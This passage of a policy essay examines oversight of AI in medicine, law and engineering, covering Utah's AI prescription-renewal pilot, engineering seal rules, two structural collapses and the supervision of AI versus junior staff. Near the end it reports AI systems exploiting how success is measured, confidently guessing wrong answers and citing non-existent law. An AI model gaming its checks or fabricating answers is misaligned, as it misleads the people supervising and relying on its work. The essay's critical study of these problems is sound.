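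The researchers tested the arrangement with actors who played patients in 60 scenarios. They compared g-AMIE with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and with a group of primary care doctors who had less than five years' experience. Both groups worked under the same ban on giving advice. More experienced doctors, who had supervised people before, reviewed the cases from all three, and independent doctors rated the results without knowing who had done the work.

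According to those ratings, g-AMIE took better histories, wrote better summaries and proposed better diagnoses and plans than either human group. The final decisions, after the supervising doctor's edits, were also better. Reviewing a case took less of a doctor's time than a whole consultation had in earlier research.

The paper concedes that the experiment does not replicate existing clinical practice and probably underestimates what clinicians can do. The format was designed for the AI system, and doctors rarely have to take a history without saying what they think. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants outperformed the less experienced doctors on many measures, and the researchers suggest that this was partly because they were more used to such constrained interviews.

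The study also does not measure how well the doctors supervised. If g-AMIE's drafts were better to begin with, the final decisions would be better even if the supervising doctors never caught a mistake. Measuring what the doctors added would require comparing each draft with the version they approved and counting the errors they removed and introduced. The paper's picture of the doctor's screen shows why this is difficult. It reproduces a real note from the study that did not mention that the patient might need to go into hospital. Nothing on the page is false, so a reviewer has to think of that possibility unprompted.

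The doctor can check the summary against what the patient wrote in the transcript. But reading the transcript takes time, and it contains only what the patient was asked about or volunteered.

### Utah's prescription pilot

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described the pilot as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in medical decisions about renewals. The pilot goes further than the Google design because, in its later phases, renewals would reach the pharmacy before any doctor reviewed them.

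The agreement that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed in October 2025 allows Doctronic's system to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new drug or change a dose. The agreement lists about 190 permitted drugs, including blood-pressure pills, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, and excludes controlled substances. Doctronic also left out all injectable drugs. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

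In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that the list also leaves out drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. That is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes lisinopril, metformin for diabetes, and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests. The office also noted that kidney function is relevant to metformin, and proposed requiring blood tests for people who take the diuretic chlorthalidone. Because lisinopril is on the list, the list would not have protected the lisinopril patient whose kidneys were failing.

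Doctronic's system must escalate a case to one of the company's doctors if dispensing records show a newer prescription with a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the patient's condition suggests a complication. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI system produced the renewal and can refer it back to the company's doctors.

Most of these safeguards work only if something looks wrong. The system is supposed to ask about recent laboratory tests, but a patient who never heard her result could truthfully answer that she had been tested and felt fine. Neither the system nor the pharmacist would then have a reason to stop.

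The agreement reduces the doctors' role in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | When doctors review | Share of renewals reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Before the renewal goes to the pharmacy | All |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Afterwards | All |
| Three | Everyone after that | Monthly, afterwards | 5–10 per cent |

The state later made the first step harder to complete. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications must now advance separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. The office also removed butalbital, a sedative found in some headache pills, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug.

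The agreement requires Doctronic to measure several things before it moves on, including how often the doctors agree with the system, but sets no pass mark for any of them. The state is stricter with a newer type of pilot, in which an AI system may diagnose a condition such as mild acne and prescribe for it. In the first stage, two independent doctors must approve each prescription. To advance, the system needs at least 95 per cent agreement over hundreds of cases and must not have missed any "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that rules out treatment.

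### What the first five months' figures measure

Utah published results from the pilot's first five months in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 per cent. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91 per cent of the time. In the other 9 per cent, the first doctor wanted more information and a second doctor reviewed the request. At least one doctor found renewal appropriate for 97 per cent of the recommended renewals. Doctors agreed with 69 per cent of the escalations and thought the rest overly cautious.

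Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give the number of cases. If there had been 250 requests, the percentages would mean that the system recommended 180 renewals and escalated the other 70 cases. The first doctor would have approved about 164 of the renewals and questioned 16, and the second doctor would have overruled the first on about 11 of those 16. The doctors would have considered about 22 of the 70 escalations overcautious.

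The 97 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks because only the renewals that the first doctor questioned went to a second doctor, and approval from either was enough. This procedure could raise the agreement rate above 91 per cent but not lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the 164 approvals, they might have questioned some of them.

The 91 per cent agreement rate should also be compared with a baseline. If "overly cautious" means that the doctor would have renewed the prescription, the doctors in this example favoured renewal in about 186 of the 250 cases. A program that approved every request would therefore have agreed with them 74 per cent of the time. Doctronic's system clearly did better than that on the renewals it recommended.

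The more serious limitation is that agreement does not measure accuracy. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the doctors used the information the AI system had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If that information leaves out a bad kidney test, the system recommends renewal, the doctor agrees, and the case counts as a success. Some of the doctors who wanted more information asked for laboratory results. They may have been the ones who noticed that something was missing, but the second doctors overruled most of them.

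For the same reason, nobody can calculate the reviewers' detection rate from these figures. That would require knowing how many of the system's recommendations were wrong, including those that every reviewer approved.

The reviewers also work for Doctronic, which has an interest in high agreement because it helps the company reach the phases in which it needs fewer doctors. Even honest doctors may have been swayed, because they knew what the system had recommended before they decided, and experiments suggest that AI advice can influence doctors even when no money is involved. Much better evidence would come from outside doctors who had the patients' full records and decided each case without seeing the recommendation, and from following up the patients to see whether any came to harm.

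The results could also make the system less careful. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals in response to the "overly cautious" verdicts. If the reviewers were wrong about some of those cases, the company would be training the system to repeat their mistakes. But according to the state's data sheet, the office welcomes overcaution in a new system and is not rushing to reduce it.

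The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides it showed to the medical board, reports that the doctors agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that the system's recommendations fall within the normal range of medical opinion. However, two doctors who read the same incomplete questionnaire can agree and both be wrong.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident. Doctronic rated the risk in cases where doctors and the system disagreed, and rated none worse than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to trick the system found vulnerabilities, though the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. This direct evidence about safety is mildly reassuring, but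 doctors were still checking every renewal, so the absence of incidents is weak evidence of how the system would do alone. Harm from a wrong dose can also take longer than three months to appear.

In March 2026, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* criticised the pilot for having no plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one. Seven months into the partnership, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. The agreement's 12-month term ran until October 2026, and continuing beyond that required a new decision by the office. The state does not appear to have published the evaluation's findings or announced a move to phase two.

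### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned about the agreement only after the system went live. In a letter dated 20 April and signed by 11 of its 14 members, it asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at each renewal, because the dose may need to change, side effects or interactions may have appeared, or the drug may have stopped working. Without that reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

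The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the heads of the division and the AI office replied that practising medical specialists had reviewed the plan before the launch and that it included many of their suggestions. They argued that the programme was already operating safely at the standard of care because a doctor was reviewing every renewal in phase one. They also reminded the board that its role is advisory, and added in a footnote that letters like the board's should result from public meetings.

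The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that the board then voted unanimously, at a public meeting on 21 May, to ratify the letter, although two members explained why they had not signed it. Alan Smith, the board's chair, warned that the system's output can only be as good as the information it receives, and that patients may leave out parts of their medical history, intentionally or not. The board and the AI office have since set up a joint working group.

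The state's reply answered only part of the objection. A doctor's approval gives some protection in phase one, but the board objected to renewals without clinical reassessment, which the later phases would allow. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, opposed any plan to let an AI system approve renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time. Even for phase one, the state assumed that a doctor who reviews a renewal will notice when it is unsafe. This is the first substitution claim, and the state had little evidence for it beyond the agreement rates.

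The state has a better argument about the care patients would get without the pilot. As the office had pointed out, many clinicians already approve renewals from a queue without much individual review. In most states, including Utah, a pharmacist can also give an emergency refill of many drugs based on dispensing records alone. A patient who cannot get an appointment may stop taking her pills, and the office cites an estimate that failure to take medication as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. If the board compares the pilot with a careful doctor who has time to look up every blood test, it is using a standard of care that many patients do not get.

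But the office accepted that this defence is incomplete. Emergency doctors who lack a patient's records can at least examine the patient. The pilot deals with long-term illness, where past test results and how they have changed matter most. As the Stanford summary points out, an expiring prescription also gives doctors a chance to see patients and check on other problems. Automatic renewal could take that chance away.

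The office recommended that, by each patient's second visit, Doctronic offer both to obtain the patient's health record and to provide a free video appointment, and record the reason if the patient declines. It considered requiring one of the two but decided against it because about 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and the requirement might exclude the people whom the pilot could help most. For blood thinners, the office proposed stricter rules, including screening questions about bleeding before each refill, current laboratory values on file, and a visit to a doctor at about 90 days.

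This compromise keeps the service open to people without a doctor, but the lisinopril patient, who has one, could decline both offers and still get her pills. It would be safer to require the record when one exists and offer the video appointment to everyone else.

### The name on the prescription and the insurance behind it

The state's *Frequently Asked Questions* tell patients that every renewal has an accountable practitioner, because each one carries a licensed doctor's name. They also state that the licensing standards for these doctors are unchanged. But the licensing division has promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, which makes that assurance doubtful, especially in phase three, when the doctor may never have seen the renewal.

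The wording may even put careful doctors at a disadvantage. The promise covers doctors who rely on the system "solely by being the named prescriber" and do not deal directly with the patient or another health care provider. Read literally, it protects a doctor who only lends a name, but a doctor who examines the draft or telephones the patient can still face discipline for a mistake. The state probably did not intend this. Under the English rule for paralegals, by contrast, sham supervision exposes people to more punishment.

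Federal regulators are unlikely to fill the gap soon. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

That leaves an injured patient mainly with a claim for compensation. When the pilot began, Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company could not be held liable for medical malpractice and that the service did not create a doctor–patient relationship. They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the office proposed removing the malpractice waiver altogether and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. It now tells patients that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

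The office also requires the companies to carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers risks from AI, or to insure themselves, before they enrol any patients. Doctronic's October 2025 agreement contains no insurance clause, so the requirement may have come later. Outside insurance is safer for patients because the insurer has its own reasons to investigate how often the system makes mistakes, and can still pay if the company fails. If a start-up insures itself, a patient's compensation depends on the company having enough money left when she claims.

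## Engineering: the seal and responsible charge

Utah promised not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on prescriptions that an AI system renewed. American engineering boards, by contrast, treat it as misconduct for an engineer to sign a design they did not direct, even if the design is sound. Engineering probably has the strictest rules of the three professions about what a reviewer must do before signing. Even so, a hotel walkway in Kansas City and a footbridge in Miami collapsed after engineers had signed all the reviews that were supposed to catch the mistakes.

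### What an engineer declares by sealing a drawing

Professional engineers in the United States hold a state licence, usually after an engineering degree, four years' experience and examinations. They sign final drawings and reports and add a seal, which is a stamp or digital mark with their name and licence number. Unlicensed recent graduates, technicians and drafters do much of the underlying work. City building departments generally require sealed drawings before they permit a large building, and they rarely repeat the calculations.

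An engineer who seals a drawing declares that they were in responsible charge of the work, meaning that they had the control and knowledge of it that the state requires. The seal does not guarantee that the drawing contains no mistakes. Rule 56.0701(d) of the North Carolina Administrative Code's *Rules of Professional Conduct* forbids engineers to seal any plan unless they were in responsible charge "through direct control and personal supervision". They must have the authority to change, reject or approve the work, and must use it both during the work and at the end. They must personally know the scope and limitations of the work, be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions in detail, and accept full responsibility.

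The rule also puts the burden of proof on the engineer, who must keep the records, calculations and drawings that show responsible charge. An engineer who supervised carefully but kept no records could have trouble proving responsible charge.

Until May 2024, North Carolina engineers could be in responsible charge only of their own employees' work. The state board then extended the rule to subcontractors and other outsiders. In *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge*, the board's lawyer, Tripp (2024), warned that this increased engineers' duties, because they could no longer hire people and then supervise them inadequately. Tripp also reprinted a former board member's ten-question test, which asks engineers, among other things, whether they were involved from start to finish, spent enough time during the work to understand the details, and know the capabilities and methods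 of the people who did it.

An engineer must have been in responsible charge of every plan they seal, so reviewing only a sample of plans is rarely enough. An English solicitor, by contrast, may be able to supervise routine claims by checking a few of them. Within each plan, the engineer can still choose which calculations to repeat, and the rule does not specify how many.

### Plan stamping

Suppose a builder has warehouse drawings from an unlicensed designer and pays an engineer $500 to seal them. Engineers call this plan stamping. A separate North Carolina rule, *21 N.C. Admin. Code 56.1101*, makes it misconduct to seal another individual's work without having been in responsible charge of it, so the engineer has broken the rule even if every beam is the right size.

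Under a set of amendments to Wisconsin's rules, published by the Wisconsin Legislature, "mere assumption" of responsibility for work "without having control of the work" does not count as responsible charge. This directly contradicts the second substitution claim, that a named accountable person makes close supervision unnecessary. Wisconsin engineers also may not delegate professional responsibility to unlicensed people, or sign an agreement that lets an unqualified person control their judgement about public safety.

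Boards have reason to punish an engineer for sealing a design without directing the work, even if the design is good, though this may seem harsh. If they acted only on bad designs, they would often have to wait for a structure to fail. A roof beam that is too weak for the heaviest snow in 50 years can look fine for decades, and the building department relies on the seal instead of checking the beam itself. Finished drawings also leave out much of the reasoning behind them. They show the size of a foundation, but may not show that the designer took the soil strength from a report on the plot next door. An engineer who directed the work is more likely to know that.

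One reasonable objection is that an engineer who receives finished drawings, visits the site and repeats every calculation may understand the design better than a busy supervisor who attended all the meetings. North Carolina's rule has two exceptions that partly address this. An engineer may take over from a licensed colleague who has become unavailable, or adopt a plan that an engineer from another state has already sealed. The new engineer must still meet all the duties of responsible charge, including giving direction "throughout the development of the work", which is hard to apply to a finished plan. Presumably the board expects an examination thorough enough for the new engineer to redesign whatever they disagree with. Both exceptions require the original work to be a licensed engineer's, so neither would apply to the warehouse.

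An AI system is probably not "another individual" under rule 56.1101. But rule 56.0701(d) covers any plan for which the engineer was not in responsible charge, regardless of who or what drew it. An engineer who stamps an AI system's drawings without reading them can therefore be disciplined for the stamping itself.

### North Carolina's demand for reproducibility

In July 2025 the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors approved its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*. They apply whether AI assists with the design or produces the final version. Engineers must control the work directly, oversee the data that the AI system receives, and be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". They may give an AI system only data that a licensed person has verified, and should not use AI on projects they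 are not already competent to do. They must also keep records of the inputs, how they assessed the tool and how they validated its results.

Most of this applies the existing rule to new software, but the demand for reproducibility goes further. Rule 56.0701(d) requires engineers to be able to answer questions about the design, and an engineer could explain convincingly why an unusual roof truss is safe without being able to design it themselves. The guidelines are not a rule, so that engineer might have a defence, though a risky one, since they bear the burden of proof.

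The board does not make clear how much it wants. In a later passage, it asks that engineers be able to understand and replicate the results and, "if necessary", reproduce them, but it does not explain how replicating differs from reproducing or when reproducing becomes necessary. The sensible interpretation is that the engineer must be able to produce an adequate design for the same job and confirm the numbers in the AI system's version. "Output" can hardly mean the identical drawing, since two good engineers will lay out the same floor differently, and a language model may give different layouts on two successive attempts.

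The wording requires only that engineers be able to reproduce the work. If they had to repeat everything, they would save little or no time, which is a general problem with re-deriving results. Maintaining the ability takes less work on each project, but a firm still has to keep people who can design a truss without the tool, and they need to do it often enough to stay good at it. New graduates who have always worked with AI would need to learn the manual method mainly so that they could supervise.

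Engineers already rely on software whose output they could never reproduce by hand. Structural engineers commonly use finite-element programs, which divide a structure into many small pieces and calculate how each one moves under load. A model with 10,000 connection points, each of which can shift in three directions and rotate about three axes, has 60,000 unknowns. Solving the equations for n unknowns by ordinary elimination takes about n³/3 multiplications, which here is about 7 × 10¹³, or more than two million years of work at one per second. Most of the numbers are zero, which lets the programs skip much of this work, but an engineer with a calculator would still need several lifetimes to do the rest.

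North Carolina's guidelines require independence only from AI programs, so using a finite-element program does not break them. An engineer can run the same model in a competing program and should get nearly the same answer, because both solve the same published equations. The engineer can also check that the forces on the foundations add up to the weight of the building, and check a few important beams by hand. For a simple beam, the greatest bending moment is wL²/8, where w is the load per metre and L is the span. A load of 20 kilonewtons per metre over 8 metres gives 160 kilonewton-metres, which takes less than a minute to calculate. If the program gives 40 kilonewton-metres, something is wrong with the model.

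These checks verify the program's result without reproducing all of it, and engineers could check many AI-drafted designs the same way. An AI system might propose a truss layout the engineer would never have thought of, but the engineer can still calculate the forces in it with conventional software. In such cases reproducibility is a stricter test than safety requires. The test makes more sense where an AI system chooses the loads, the soil strength or the applicable parts of the building code, because an engineer who could not have made those choices would have difficulty noticing a wrong one.

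### Position Statement 6.10 and an engineer's cursory review

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), the national body of the state licensing boards, adopted a milder standard in August 2025. Position Statement 6.10, in the *Manual of Policy and Position Statements* (2025), requires engineers to perform "independent checks to confirm accuracy and reliability" before they use an AI system's output. The results should be verifiable, with a record of the methods, data sources and assumptions. An engineer can meet this standard by checking the unusual truss, even if they could not have designed it. But the statement does not specify how independent a check must be, so a second AI system might qualify, although it could not provide the reproduction "independently from any AI program" that North Carolina requires.

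The position statement has no legal force unless a state adopts it. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors passed the statement on to the state's engineers for their "awareness and consideration" in a letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), and noted that Idaho had not made it law. The board also reported a noticeable national increase in the use of AI to generate plans and technical analyses. In a policy advisory, the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors called AI software a tool that the state's engineering laws do not directly ban.

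The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a membership body, has applied responsible charge to AI in more detail. Its Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions about anonymous engineers, which guide the profession but cannot take away anyone's licence. In Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, "Engineer A" is an experienced environmental engineer. The mentor who used to review Engineer A's reports has just retired. A client wants a report on a groundwater contaminant and designs for modifying groundwater infrastructure at a site that Engineer A has monitored for over a year. Engineer A uses unfamiliar AI software to draft both.

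Engineer A checks the report's key facts against journal articles, searches for copied phrases, edits the text and seals it. The engineer gives the designs only a cursory review and makes a few adjustments for the site. The client finds that some dimensions do not line up and that the plans leave out safety features that local regulations require.

The Board answered three questions:

| Question | The Board's answer |
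|---|---|
| Was it ethical to use AI for the report, given the thorough check? | Partly. The review was good enough, but Engineer A uploaded the client's private information without permission and left out technical citations. |
| Was it ethical to use AI for the designs, given a review "at a high level"? | Using the tool was not unethical in itself. Sealing the designs without having kept responsible charge was. |
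| Did Engineer A have to tell the client about the AI? | No, unless the contract required it. Engineers should consider doing so when AI plays a significant role. |

The Board's third answer fits poorly with its own discussion, where it argued that AI had shaped the documents so much that the duty to credit engineering work warranted disclosure. The Board probably did not want to create a duty that no general guideline yet imposed.

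The second answer leaves open what Engineer A should have done differently. The Board complained that Engineer A had no comprehensive process for verifying the designs, which suggests that a careful check of the finished plans would have been enough. But it also quoted NSPE's definition of responsible charge, under which reviewing documents "after preparation without involvement in the design and development process" is never enough. The Board's comparison with an engineering intern suggests a way to meet both requirements. The engineer sets guidelines and constraints before the work starts, then challenges the recommendations and makes sure to understand the result. Engineer A could have listed the safety features the groundwater designs required before asking for a draft, then checked the draft against that list.

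The Board inferred that the review was inadequate partly from the errors the client found. Under the rules on plan stamping, Engineer A would have been at fault for the same cursory review even if the software had made no errors, although nobody would have had much reason to complain.

Licensing boards may in practice decide how strict these standards are when they investigate complaints. Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, wrote in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026) that an investigator should ask whether AI was the right tool, used in the right way under proper oversight, with the engineer accepting full responsibility. Cornett, who is not yet a licensed engineer, recommended using AI for scheduling, summaries and other office work before using it on anything that needs a seal. This would reduce the harm from mistakes while firms learn to use the tools, but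 checking AI-drafted meeting notes would teach them little about checking an AI-drafted bridge design.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, and killed 114 people. One walkway crossed the lobby at the fourth floor, and the other hung directly below it at the second. Each rested on hollow steel beams that hung from the ceiling on steel rods. Each beam was made of two channels welded together.

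In the original design, each rod ran from the ceiling through a fourth-floor beam to a second-floor beam, with a nut under each beam to hold it up. To get a nut to the middle of the rod, the steel fabricator, Havens Steel, would have had to cut a screw thread along much of the rod's length. Havens changed the design to use two shorter rods, one from the ceiling to the fourth-floor beam and the other from that beam to the second-floor beam.

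If P is the load that each walkway puts on one set of rods, the forces were as follows.

| Part | One long rod, as designed | Two rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Rod between the ceiling and the fourth floor | 2P | 2P |
| Rod between the fourth and second floors | P | P |
| Nut under the second-floor beam | P | P |
| Nut under the fourth-floor beam | P | 2P |

In the original design, the lower walkway's weight went straight up the rod and bypassed the fourth-floor beam. After the change, the lower walkway hung from the upper one, and the nut under the fourth-floor beam had to hold up both. Similarly, if two people are hanging from a rope and the lower one lets go to hold the other's ankles, the rope carries the same weight, but the upper person's hands carry twice as much.

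The National Bureau of Standards, the federal laboratory that investigated, found that the original connection would have had only about 60 per cent of the strength that the city's building code required. Doubling the load reduced that to about 30 per cent. A crowd was in the lobby for a dance and people were watching from the walkways when one of the beams gave way around its nut, and the rest could not take the extra load.

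The change appeared on the shop drawings, the detailed plans from which a fabricator makes the steel parts. GCE, the structural engineering firm, had to review these before Havens could start. GCE received 42 shop drawings in February 1979 and returned them ten days later with its review stamp. A technician checked them for the project engineer, Daniel Duncan, who worked under Jack Gillum, the engineer whose seal was on the structural design. Havens later testified that it had telephoned GCE for approval of the change, but GCE denied this. Nobody at GCE calculated whether the connection could carry the load, either as originally designed or as changed.

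A reviewer could have compared the rods with the original design and found nothing wrong, because the forces in the rods had not changed and only the force on one nut had. To find the error, someone had to ask how the beam was attached to the rod, then do a short calculation that any structural engineer could have done. GCE did not do that calculation, although it could have met North Carolina's later standard of being "capable of reproducing the output".

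That October, GCE missed another chance to find the weak connections when part of the lobby roof collapsed during construction. The firm investigated and assured the owner and architect that the whole atrium was safe.

Missouri's licensing board brought a case against both engineers. An administrative judge found them guilty of gross negligence, misconduct and unprofessional conduct, and they lost their Missouri licences. In Duncan v Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors (1988), they argued that engineers customarily left such connections for the fabricator to design. The state's Court of Appeals rejected this argument. GCE had not told Havens in its drawings to design the connection, and the engineers were responsible for making sure it was safe.

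Gillum also argued that he should not lose his licence for other people's negligence. The court replied that Missouri law makes engineers personally responsible for the documents they seal, and that they cannot delegate this responsibility to an employee. It defined gross negligence as conduct that shows conscious indifference to a professional duty, which could include sealing a design without making sure anyone had checked its critical parts.

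The judgment strongly affirms accountability, but Gillum had been responsible for the sealed drawings from the start. His licence and reputation depended on the walkways for two and a half years after GCE stamped the shop drawings, but that risk did not lead anyone to do the calculation.

### The Florida International University bridge

The Hyatt's engineers never did the critical calculation. The Miami designers got theirs wrong, and a second firm hired to check the design independently did not check that part.

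Florida International University was building a concrete footbridge over an eight-lane road. Its main span was a truss, a frame of diagonal and vertical members between the walking deck and a roof. Workers built the 174-foot span beside the road and moved it into place on 10 March 2018, before the rest of the bridge existed. Five days later it collapsed onto cars waiting at a traffic light, killing six people.

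The span failed at its northern end, at the joint, or node, where a diagonal and a vertical member met the deck. The diagonal pushed down and outwards, so the joint had to stop it from sliding along the deck. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal investigator, found that the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had underestimated the force at this joint and overestimated the joint's ability to resist it.

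Florida required an independent peer review for this kind of bridge, so FIGG hired another engineering firm, Louis Berger, which built its own computer model and certified the plans. But according to the NTSB, Louis Berger did not check the nodes. It also modelled only the completed bridge, so it never examined the stage when the main span stood alone, which is when the span fell. The NTSB concluded that the inadequate peer review contributed to the collapse.

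Louis Berger first offered to do the review in ten weeks for $110,000, but agreed to seven weeks and $61,000. Its engineer told investigators that the budget and schedule did not allow for analysing the nodes and construction stages. The NTSB also found that the firm lacked the state qualification for this kind of review. FIGG chose and paid its own reviewer, and both firms had an interest in finishing the job.

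Unlike the engineers in Kansas City, Louis Berger did a substantial amount of independent calculation and reproduced some of the designer's results. But its review did not cover the most dangerous part of the bridge, and the certificate gave the university and the state little warning of this. The NTSB recommended that Florida require peer reviewers to check the calculations for all forces at the nodes.

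Cracks had also appeared near the bridge's northern node before the move, and they grew much larger afterwards. On the morning of the collapse, FIGG's engineers met with the builder, the university and the state and told them the cracks did not make the bridge unsafe. A crew then began tightening the steel rods inside the damaged diagonal, following a plan from FIGG that no independent engineer had reviewed. The bridge fell while they were working, with traffic still running underneath.

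## How supervising an AI system differs from supervising a junior

Lawmakers and professional bodies wrote most of these supervision rules with human delegates in mind. When a resident covers a ward with an attending on call, the hospital relies on the resident to phone when a case is beyond them, and on the attending to know which residents tend not to call. An AI system gives its supervisor much less of this help. But a firm can test an AI system in ways that no trainee would accept.

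### Duties and discipline

In American legal ethics, Model Rule 5.2 covers a junior lawyer's responsibilities when working under supervision. Under the North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 5.2 Responsibilities of a Subordinate Lawyer*, the professional rules bind a lawyer "notwithstanding that the lawyer acted at the direction of another person". A junior lawyer must therefore refuse a partner's instruction to cite a case she knows is invented, and she risks her licence if she doesn't.

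The rule makes an exception for arguable questions. Suppose a junior and a partner disagree about whether two clients' interests conflict. If the partner's view is reasonable, the junior can follow it without breaking the rules, even if someone successfully challenges it later. A comment to Maryland's version, *Md. R. Att'y 19-305.2*, explains that someone has to decide such questions, ordinarily the supervisor. If a question has only one reasonable answer, both lawyers are equally responsible for acting on it.

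A junior's own duties make supervision easier, because the supervisor is not the only person with a reason to stop a bad filing. An AI system has no such duties, but its developers can train it to refuse improper requests, and it may do so more reliably than a nervous trainee.

The loss is smaller than it appears. Rule 5.2 covers only lawyers, so a paralegal can lose a job but has no licence to lose. Professional duties also work best at stopping juniors from doing things they know are wrong. The junior solicitor at Pinsent Masons had such duties and still let an AI system do the thinking.

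### Saying "I don't know"

A trainee who can't find an answer will usually say so, which tells the supervisor where to look. Language models often make up an answer instead. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test run by the independent evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often they do this. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model must write its own answers to 3,000 questions without using tools. The questions cover fields such as law, health and engineering.

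The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It is easier to think of it as a guessing rate. The two OpenAI figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the others from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026). The last column shows how many wrong answers each rate would mean for a model that failed to answer 300 questions correctly.

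| Model | Guessing rate | Wrong answers out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% | 177 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 55% | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% | 150 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort (Google) | 11% | 33 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% | 12 |

The share of a model's answers that are wrong depends on how much the model knows as well as on its guessing rate. Suppose two models each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and never give partial answers. One guesses at a rate of 59 per cent, so its reviewer sees 877 answers, of which 177, or about one in five, are wrong. The other guesses at 4 per cent, so its reviewer sees 712 answers, of which 12 are wrong. A model that answered 900 correctly and guessed at 59 per cent would give only 59 wrong answers.

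These results don't show how trainees would do on the same questions, and a system that can search a law library should need to guess less. Trainees also have gaps they are unaware of, like the SRA's fictional paralegals who didn't realise they should read the leases. Even so, a model that guesses half the time is harder to supervise, because its guesses look like its other answers. A firm can look up the guessing rate before choosing a system, which it can't do for job applicants.

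### Whether an explanation shows how the result came about

Supervisors often ask juniors how they reached an answer. The junior's account may be incomplete or self-serving, but the junior remembers doing the work, and a few follow-up questions will usually show whether they read the case. A language model asked the same question generates more text, which may describe how it reached the answer or may be a plausible justification that has little to do with how it did.

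The reasons an AI system gives can be wrong even when they look precise. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions and told them to ground their answers in a legal source. In a subset of the written answers, only about half of the cited sources were correct. The rest were the wrong law for the question or did not exist. Models that scored higher for addressing the question directly also tended to be less accurate. A reviewer who looks for the usual signs of a weak memo, such as vagueness or digression, may therefore miss the worst answers. Error rates are probably lower now, because the tested models had no internet access and stronger ones have come out since.

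An AI system can also reach the right result for the wrong reason, for example by exploiting the way someone measures its success. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, give this as a reason to review how a system worked as well as what it produced. They interviewed 17 software developers, most of them at Microsoft, who supervise AI agents that write code. The developers found the agents' code hard to review, and one shortcut was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. The developers also did some of their supervision earlier, by agreeing a plan with the agent before it started and watching it work. This is more useful to the supervisor than an explanation after the fact, but it takes more of their time.

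An explanation is still useful as a list of claims to check. If the system states that lisinopril is safe for a patient because her last kidney test was normal, the doctor can look for the test. A log of the files the system opened would show whether they included one.

### Learning where the delegate is weak

After six months, a partner may know that a trainee drafts well but gets dates wrong, and will check the dates. An AI system's weak areas can be harder to predict. Manrique and colleagues found that the models averaged 81 per cent on multiple-choice questions about labour law and 71 per cent on administrative law. Their written answers were most reliable on questions of medium complexity. They did worse on hard questions and, more surprisingly, on simple ones, such as which authority has the power to decide a matter. Most supervisors would skim a junior's answers to simple questions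 and concentrate on the hard ones, which would be a mistake with these models.

Users of the same system can share what they learn about it, so its weaknesses should be quicker to find than a single trainee's. But this knowledge goes out of date when the developer releases a new version. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guessing rate fell from 92 per cent to 51 per cent between one OpenAI model and its successor.

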